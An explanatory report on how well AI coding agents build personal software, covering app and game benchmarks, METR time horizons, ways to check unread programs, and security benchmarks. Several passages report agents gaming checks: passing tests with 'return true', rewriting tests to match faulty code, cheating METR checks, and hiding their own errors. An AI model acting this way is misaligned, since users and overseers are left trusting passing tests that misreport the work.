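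Claude Opus 4.7 did best in these May 2026 results. About 77% of its games were at least usable, but only 20% were excellent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 64% and 16%. Newer models would presumably do better.

The agents did much worse on the hardest games. Across all the agents, about three quarters of the games in the two easier groups were usable, compared with 52% in the third group and 13% in the hardest. Checking only that the page loaded would have missed many of the failures. Kimi K2.5's version of *Breakout*, for example, opened normally but broke when the player pressed start.

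The 20% figure is probably too low. People also played 43 of the games, and they agreed with the automatic player 85% of the time on whether a game was usable, but only half the time on the exact label. In 12 cases, people rated a game excellent and the automatic player rated it only usable. Neither label measures whether a game is fun.

### Counting only apps that are fully correct

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the app builder Replit, the investment firm Georgian and Carnegie Mellon University, scores whole apps. Its tasks are based on 15 real apps made by Replit's users. Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% of the tasks fully correct on the first try and GPT-5.2 got 42%, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. ViBench's automatic grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps, much better than the grader in Vibe Code Bench.

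Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 87.8% and GPT-5.5 86.5%. These figures are nearly double those from months earlier, but they cover only apps built from scratch, while the earlier ones also include adding features to existing apps. A count of whole apps passed would give 87.5% (21 of 24) or 91.7% (22 of 24), so 87.8% suggests an average over many runs or a share of test steps. Vaezipoor works for Georgian, a major investor in Replit.

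Google's Android Bench 2.0 reports both how much of an average task a model completes and how many tasks it finishes correctly, and the second figure is much lower. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84.7% of the work on an average task but finished only 32.7% of tasks correctly (Android Developers, *Android Bench 2.0*). In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 80.9% of the work and finished 40.0% of tasks correctly (Android Developers, *Leaderboard Archive*).

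Most of the 30 tasks involve changing or converting existing apps, so these numbers are weak evidence about personal software. But one task is to build a new app that searches for books. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five attempts, while Opus 5.5 completed 85% of the work on average but failed every time. For a task like this, the choice of model can determine whether someone gets a correct app.

### When the app keeps growing

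Vibe Code Bench and WebGameBench test only the first version of an app, but people usually keep asking for changes. Zhong and colleagues found that models added features to a sound existing app more easily than they built a new one. When the models had to extend their own code, though, seven of the nine did worse and many more of the results failed completely, because faults in the first version interfered with the second.

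*FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable on four apps. Each system built a first version of every app, added a feature, reorganized the code and changed a feature. The researchers checked every stage by hand and found 23 different failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system.

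## How long a programming job can an agent finish alone?

In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on programming jobs that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they could do the same with jobs of up to 27 hours, according to METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR calls this length a model's time horizon. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of jobs, all with results that a computer can check. In a company's ordinary work, agents can finish only much shorter jobs.

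### How METR measures it

A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) therefore proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. METR gives the same tasks to people and to agents. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and an automatic check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes finding the cause of one failing test as a typical one-hour task and writing a simple browser game as one that takes about eight hours.

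According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.

The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent passed the check by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

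ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The number *α* is higher for more capable models, and *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

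### Reading the curve for GPT-5

In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points are enough to recover the curve. At 80% the left side of the formula is ln 4, or 1.39. Getting from 137 minutes down to 25 takes 2.45 halvings, so *β* is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57, and *α* is about 4.0 with *t* in minutes. The curve then gives these chances of success:

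| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of finishing a job, halving the job's length raises that chance only to 64%, and halving it again raises it to 76%. On the same curve, a 99% chance would require a job of about 30 seconds, but that figure isn't reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

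A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can keep running. Opus 5.5 worked on Battle Drones for 12 hours, but a person might have needed far more or far less time to make the same changes. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the models METR tested succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take them more than about four hours (METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). These are some of the time horizons METR has published since then. The Opus 4.5 figure appears in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein.

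| Model | Published | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Original set |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Enlarged set |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Newer, harder tasks |

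Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 over 20 months is log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months for the whole period, it would have reached 47 hours. The two rates may differ because progress sped up, because the newer tasks are harder for their length, or both. The 27-fold increase is only a rough figure because the first and last rows of the table come from different tasks.

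Either rate is much faster than the earlier trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if METR could measure it at all. The November figure is close to her January guess, but she was predicting results on tasks like METR's older ones, so it doesn't show which guess was more accurate.

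### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's 50% point accurately only if it has plenty of tasks that the model usually passes and plenty that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly exhausted the larger set too.

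METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could be about five times as high. The test set contained only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's horizon chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

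METR made the November tasks to address this problem, but long tasks take a lot of work to make. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one 30-hour task could take 120 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra says this happens more often with the long tasks, which now matter most.

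Cotra also doubts that the idea still makes sense for jobs of several weeks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among five people, because each step depends on the one before. But a month's work on an online shop can be split, with one person building the checkout while another builds the inventory page. If most large projects are bundles of shorter jobs, agents that can reliably do 80-hour jobs might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

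Precise instructions already make a large difference. By the time Cotra wrote, agents had built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. That job would take a person weeks or months, far more than the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6. But a C compiler, unlike a household app, has an exact published specification and a great many existing tests.

### Who the humans are

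METR's testers see each task for the first time. Someone who already knows a project might do in 20 minutes what takes a tester two hours, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. This difference matters less for personal software, which is usually new to everyone.

The timings also leave out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for them, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ a good deal in speed. If METR's testers were faster or slower than average by a typical amount, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.5's anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

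The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Testers who are equally slow on all tasks lengthen the old and new horizons by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, those tasks would look too short and recent progress would look slower than it was.

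Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, using results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so it is probably less precise than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially but warn that the longer tasks METR adds may not get harder at the same steady rate.

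### Tidy tasks and real work

The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy, since real jobs often have vague goals and no automatic check. METR largely agrees. It found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that they did substantially worse when someone judged the whole piece of work instead of running a test. It has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

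Some of the November tasks require more judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that on coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

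Figures from inside OpenAI show how large the difference can be. In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), the company estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
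| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours in October, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The kind of work also mattered. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates an even larger gap. At an 80% success rate, METR's chart implies horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. But METR hadn't measured most of the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from a general index of AI ability, which may account for some of the gap. People may also step in because they changed their minds, not because the agent failed.

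Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the chart predicts, but OpenAI's figures don't clearly support this. In October its agents succeeded more often on jobs of four to eight hours than they had in March on jobs half as long. The length of job they could finish at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started giving them easier work.

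Personal software falls between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. A fasting timer, for example, is small, new and self-contained, like a METR task. But its maker describes it less precisely than METR describes its tasks, and has no ready-made way to check the finished program.

### What a 50% chance is worth to someone who won't read the code

It may seem that a user could deal with a 50% success rate by simply trying again. If every attempt were like a fresh toss of a coin, three attempts would produce at least one working program 88% of the time. But many failures repeat. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its chance on each of the mixed tasks is 50%:

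| Attempts | At least one success, if attempts were independent | At least one success, with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

After the second or third attempt, starting over hardly helps. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all 26 models. When a model repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time.

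A user who can see the fault does better to describe it to the agent. METR's agents, like those in Vibe Code Bench, get no such help, so the table understates that user's chance of success. For a game or a beep finder, a 50% chance of success is quite useful, because a failed attempt is obvious and wastes only some time and perhaps a few dollars.

An agent that succeeds half the time is much less useful when its failures are hard to see. If a calorie estimate or a budget total has a 50% chance of being wrong, and right and wrong answers both look believable, the user doesn't know whether to try again. Retrying can even make things worse. Suppose the agent always gets the job wrong, each attempt fails in a new way, and the user notices nine out of ten faulty versions. Within ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that the user will have accepted a faulty program.

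For programs like these, the 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% one, but it still means one program in five is wrong.

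## How can a user check a program without reading it?

The most reliable check is to compare the program's results with independent answers, such as a bill worked out by hand or a test suite that other people wrote. Trying the program reveals visible faults, and agents can now find many of those too, but both people and agents tend to miss a wrong result that looks right. Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the program also wrote the tests, because it can make the same mistake in both.

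### The missing cent

Suppose three friends ask an agent for an app that splits shared bills. The agent divides each bill by the number of people and rounds to the nearest cent. With amounts in cents, the code might be:

```
def split(total, people):
    share = round(total / people)
    return [share] * people
```

A $90 dinner split three ways gives shares of $30. A $100 dinner gives shares of $33.33, which look right but add up to $99.99. For a $200 dinner, three shares of $66.67 add up to $200.01. A correct program would make one person's share of the $100 dinner $33.34.

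Someone trying the app could easily miss the fault by picking a bill like $100, which splits exactly among two, four or five people. With three people, about two thirds of real bills come out a cent too low or too high. These errors mostly cancel, so after 100 bills the total would typically be off by less than ten cents.

| Check | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Does it reveal the missing cent? |
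|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the program | Crashes, dead buttons, missing features | Believable wrong results | Only if someone adds up the shares |
| Describing faults to the agent | The cause of a fault the user has noticed | Anything the user hasn't noticed | No, but it gets the cent fixed |
| Tests by the same agent | Later changes that break something | Mistakes in both the program and the tests | Only if a test adds up the shares |
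| Known answers | Wrong results | Cases without a known answer | Yes, if one of the bills doesn't divide evenly |
| A second agent | Visible faults, steps that don't work | Rules that nobody wrote down | Only if it knows to check the total |
| Long use | Everyday faults, errors that build up | Rare situations | Probably, when the friends settle up |

### Trying the program and describing faults

Even people who are looking for bugs miss many of them. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people try 102 web apps that Claude Code had built with Opus 4.6 and list the bugs they found. Agents then tested the same apps and found many bugs that the people had missed.

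Some faults appear only after the user leaves the screen. An app may show a message that a bill was saved but still display the old total on the next page. The user can look for such faults by saving something, closing the app and reopening it. It also helps to try odd inputs, such as a bill of one cent or a group with one member.

Once a user notices a fault, describing it is usually enough to get it fixed. For *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web apps, modeling them on real bugs from public projects. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 of them. Given its own reports, which described the symptom and location of each fault, it repaired 67. Its other two repairs were arguably acceptable. In one, a dead "Reserve" button now scrolled to the list of rooms instead of opening the checkout, as it had in the original app. A user's description may be vaguer than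 the agent's, but "Fix it" was enough to get Codex to correct the raccoons' giant eyeballs, which it had missed in its own screenshots.

### Asking the agent for tests

Vibe-coded projects increasingly come with tests. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 public GitHub projects whose makers call them vibe-coded. All date from February 2025 or later and have at least five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Of these projects, 177 (52.8%) contain tests. The share rose from 18.2% of projects started in February and March 2025 to 72.2% of those started in October and November 2026. Nearly half of the projects with tests had them in the first saved version, so agents may be writing them without being asked.

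About 90% of popular projects have tests, but most of those projects are much larger than vibe-coded ones. In a control group of ordinary projects of similar age, size and language, 57.0% had tests, close enough to the 52.8% of vibe-coded projects that the difference could be chance. A lack of tests may therefore have more to do with a project's small size than with vibe coding. The control group probably also includes a lot of agent-written code, since Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 75% of new GitHub projects use agents.

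The study counted test files without judging whether the tests were good. It also covered only projects that their owners had published and labeled, so a private household app may be less likely to have tests.

Tests are useful mainly because an agent can rerun them after every change and notice when something that used to work stops working. They are less good at showing that the program was right in the first place. An agent might write either of these tests for the bill splitter:

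```
split(10000, 3) == [3333, 3333, 3333]
sum(split(10000, 3)) == 10000
```

The first test copies what the faulty program does, so it passes now and would fail if someone fixed the program. The second test is based on the app's purpose, which is to divide the whole bill, so it exposes the fault.

An agent that has just written the program is more likely to write tests of the first kind. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to short Python problems and had five models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the problem description in a new conversation. Showing the model both the code and the description was hardly better than showing it the code alone, and asking it to reason step by step didn't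 help.

Other experiments also found that faulty code misleads models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models an explicit description of the correct behavior and inputs that trigger the fault, but their corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of faults.

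These percentages are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026, because Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and excluded the faults that were easiest to catch. But the advantage of working from the description held for all five models. A user can get some of this advantage by opening a new conversation, pasting in the original request and asking for tests before the agent looks at the code.

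An agent can also get tests to pass without making the program work correctly. At the software company StrongDM, a team banned handwritten code in July 2025 and soon found its agents taking shortcuts. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, notes that "return true" can pass a narrow test. For example, if a function should decide whether someone may open a file, and the test tries only a person with permission, a function that always returns true will pass. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. In the bill splitter, it could change the expected total from 10,000 cents to 9,999. In both cases, a user who doesn't read code sees only that every test has passed.

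### Asking a second agent to test the program

A second agent can try the program in a browser, starting from a new conversation. In March 2026, agents did this badly. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 web apps made with the app builder Lovable. People wrote a checklist for each app and recorded which items failed. The agents received the original description and the running app, and had to write their own checklist, work through it and report what was broken.

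GPT-5.1 did best, finding 33% of the defects, but only 26% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 26.4 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5 found 17% of the defects. Agents often mistook a slow-loading page for a broken one, and they tended to pass an item if they saw no clear sign of failure.

Much of the difficulty was knowing what to check. A booking app shouldn't let two people reserve the same meeting room at the same time, but the person who asks for the app may never say so. GPT-5.1's checklists covered 76% of the ordinary functions but only 51% of rules like this one. With the human-written checklist instead of its own, the model found 63% of the defects.

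There don't seem to be newer scores on WebTestBench, but later models have done better on similar tests:

| Test | Apps | Best agent | Faults found | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebTestBench (March 2026) | 100 built with Lovable | GPT-5.1 | 33% | 26% |
| CATTest, by Hong and colleagues (September 2026) | 102 built with Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 38% |
| GUITAR-Bench (November 2026) | 10 open-source projects and 10 imitations of commercial apps | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 73% | Not comparable |

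The increase from 33% to 73% isn't a clean measure of progress. GUITAR-Bench uses planted faults, while the faults in CATTest arose naturally, and the agents received different amounts of information. The harness also mattered far more than in most experiments on writing code. With a simple harness that Wang and colleagues built, Opus 5.5 found only 42% of the faults.

The tested agents usually reached the right screen but did not always recognize the fault there. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had 95% of the faulty parts on its screen at some point but still missed more than a quarter of the faults. One app that converted numbers to Roman numerals was always off by one, so it turned 421 into CDXX (420). A tested agent entered 421, got CDXX and noted that the converter "works normally". In another app, a window that should have closed after the user created an item stayed open, and the agent assumed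 this was for creating several items in a row. The missing cent is the same kind of fault, because the agent can see the wrong number and still accept it.

A second agent can also read the code, but this worked less well than testing the program in the browser when Hong and colleagues compared the two methods using Opus 4.7. In the browser, the model found 43% of the bugs, and 38% of its reports were correct. When it read the code without running the program, it found 36% of the bugs, and only 11% of its reports were correct. A user who passes on all those reports for repair is asking the agent to change a lot of code that already works.

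Liang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5's false alarms about its own apps also led it to abandon 49% of their features, compared with 12% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the testing. They also tried their browser tester on ten tiny working apps and ten broken copies, each with one visible defect, such as a calculator that subtracted when it should have added. The tester rejected the broken apps in all 20 checks, but it also rejected the working apps in 5 of 20.

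The perfect score on the broken copies came from checking a stated outcome in a very small app, which is much easier than looking for unknown faults. The owner of the bill splitter can make the second agent's job similarly easy by giving it a rule, such as "the shares must always add up to the bill". The owner can write such a rule without knowing how to program, as long as they have a clear idea of what the app is for.

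### HTML parsers: a test suite that already existed

Agents have done some of their most impressive unsupervised work where other people had already written the tests. One example is the HTML parser, which turns the text of a web page into a structure that a program can use. Many pages contain mistakes, so the HTML5 standard specifies exactly how to handle them, and a public collection called html5lib-tests has thousands of examples with the correct results. The tests work for a parser in any programming language.

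Emil Stenström used them to build JustHTML, a parser in Python, with help from several models during 2025. He describes the project in Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*. The first version passed less than 1% of the tests. He got to 100%, found the program too slow, threw it away and worked up from 1% again. The project took a couple of months of his spare time and produced about 3,000 lines.

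Stenström also had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates strange input to try to crash another program. The fuzzer crashed the parser, and each crash led to a repair and a new test. The parser then handled three million generated pages without crashing. The repairs made the parser sturdier, but this kind of fuzzer can't check whether it parsed the pages correctly.

Willison doesn't count this as vibe coding, since Stenström reviewed the changes and made many of the design decisions. Willison's own JavaScript version was much closer to vibe coding. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes how he gave Codex the Python program and the tests and asked for the same program in JavaScript. He read the plan but doesn't mention reading the code, and he spent part of the time doing other things.

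The job took eight prompts and a little over four hours, and produced 9,000 lines of JavaScript. At developer prices it would have cost $29.41, but his $20 monthly subscription covered it. The agent's final report listed 8,892 tests passed and 13 skipped, all 13 involving scripts that run inside a page.

Other people then built parsers in OCaml and Swift against the same tests. Willison (2025), in *swift-justhtml*, reproduced a speed comparison in which the Python version took 4.2 seconds, the Swift version 1.3 and the JavaScript version 1.0. The tests check correctness but not speed, so a slow parser can still get a perfect score.

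### Anthropic's C compiler: an older program to compare with

The C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in early 2026 is a much larger case. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

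Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good existing test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added new tests when he saw what the agents were getting wrong. He says the checks have to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he made the agents run stricter checks before saving their work.

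Linux itself was hard to test because it either started or it didn't, so the agents couldn't tell much about where the fault was. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he trusted. His test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random few with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, those few files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them was at fault, and the program could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow the search. If one file in 1,000 was bad, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten tries.

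Someone replacing an old app can make the same kind of comparison by entering a month of records in both the old app and the new one and looking for differences. The friends with the bill splitter could enter last year's bills and compare the shares with those in their old spreadsheet.

The compiler still had serious faults. It fails to build some programs, and its code runs more slowly than code GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. For one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, the compiled code was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step, which Carlini calls cheating. The compiler's own versions of two tools that turn its output into a finished program were also faulty. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. He warns that it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, "when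 this is rarely the case".

### StrongDM: tests that the agents can't see

Few people building something new will have a ready-made test suite or an older program to compare it with. StrongDM's three-person team had to create its own checks. Its software controls who can use services such as Slack and Google Drive, so mistakes could be serious, but the team's rules still forbid humans to write or review code.

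The team replaced ordinary tests with scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the project's files, where agents can't see them and so can't rewrite them or write code that handles only those cases. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data so that a model can't score well by memorizing the answers.

The team runs the scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. The team uses these judgments to estimate the share of runs that would have satisfied the user, which it calls satisfaction. If the model approves 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. This measure suits software that contains a language model and may behave differently each time, but the judging model can be wrong too.

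The team also had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these imitations without reaching usage limits or damaging real accounts. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team then checked that widely used software for connecting to the real service also worked with the imitation. Because that software came from outside the team, it could expose a misunderstanding that the agents had built into both the product and the imitation.

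Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no human wrote the tests or built the imitations either. Hiding the scenarios stops the agents from copying the answers but doesn't ensure that the answers are right. McCarthy doesn't report satisfaction scores or how many faults reached customers, so it is hard to judge how well the method works.

The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts that cost at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Someone making a household app can still copy the cheapest part. The friends could work out five awkward bills by hand and keep the answers out of the project folder and the conversation. After each major change, they could enter the bills themselves and compare the results.

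### Why real use is better evidence than tidy tests

Programmers used to be able to judge a stranger's project partly by its appearance. Clear documentation, many tests and a long record of changes took a lot of work, so they suggested that someone had been careful. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, says he can now produce all of this in half an hour. The result looks the same as a carefully built project, even to him when the project is his own. He would rather know that somebody has used the program, ideally every day for two weeks.

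Actual use is harder to fake, and it tests the program on the user's own tasks, but two weeks is a short trial. If a program has the same chance *p* of failing at each use, the probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one use a day, fourteen days without a failure are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 19%. After 100 uses without a failure, the limit is about 3%.

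This formula doesn't apply to faults that depend on the date or on rare events. Two weeks of fasting in September, for example, would not have shown whether Paterson's timer worked on the night the clocks went back. Ordinary use also rarely reveals security flaws, because the owner isn't trying to break in.

The formula also assumes that the user notices each failure. Nobody is likely to question a share of $33.33. But if one friend paid the $100, the app will show that this friend is owed $66.67 and the other two owe $33.33 each. After both have paid, it will still show the first friend as owed one cent, which nobody owes.

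## What goes wrong in programs nobody has read?

The most serious failures occur in online programs that hold other people's data. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 apps on the public web and found at least one security flaw in 91% of them. Newer models write safe code more often than older ones, but they still fail difficult tests more than half the time. Agents have also deleted data while working, written programs that hide their own errors, and produced code that is hard to change. There is much less evidence on how often these failures happen.

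### Open databases and public keys

Many small web apps keep their data in an online database that the visitor's browser contacts directly. An app for private notes might request only the notes of the person who is signed in, so that person sees nothing wrong. But a browser can make other requests too, and the database needs its own rule to refuse them. In plain words, the rule might be:

```
allow a visitor to read a note only if
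    the visitor is signed in and wrote that note
```

Without the rule, the app looks exactly the same to its owner, but a stranger can get everyone's notes.

Programs nobody has read can also expose secret keys. A key is a password that one program uses to access another, for example when an app uses a paid AI service. A web page's code goes to every visitor's device, so a key in that code is no longer secret, even if it never appears on the screen. Whoever finds it may be able to spend the owner's money or read the owner's data. Secret keys belong on the server, in code that visitors never receive.

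### Working code and safe code

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested whether agents write code that both works and is secure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security flaw, which somebody later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no mention of the flaw. They then used one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another to check for the flaw.

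Claude Sonnet 4 did best at making the features work. In a harness called SWE-agent, it produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of all tasks. About four out of five working solutions were insecure. One task asked for the password check in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent's version accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but small differences in response time could reveal which usernames existed.

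More explicit warnings helped only a little. Telling the model which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of secure solutions to 15.1%. When the model had to identify the likely risks itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50.0%.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed, but it discounts solutions that a model copied from the published fix or remembered from training. The table combines the benchmark's earlier results with results for the models of July to September 2026 from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026).

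| Model and harness | Released | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | May 2025 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | February 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | April 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | July 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | July 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
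| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September 2026 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | November 2026 | 64.8% | 36.9% | Not comparable |

The share of working solutions that are secure has roughly tripled with newer models. But these models also complete more tasks, so someone who accepts every working program won't necessarily get fewer insecure ones. Fable 5.1 produced a working but insecure feature in about 50% of all tasks, compared with 68% for Opus 4.6 and 39% for Sonnet 4.

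In the newest result, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, Fable 5.2 only matches Fable 5.1 on security. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix, so both scores could understate what it can do.

The harness made a difference too. Fable 5 scored 19.6% for security in Claude Code but 29% in Cursor, according to Endor Labs.

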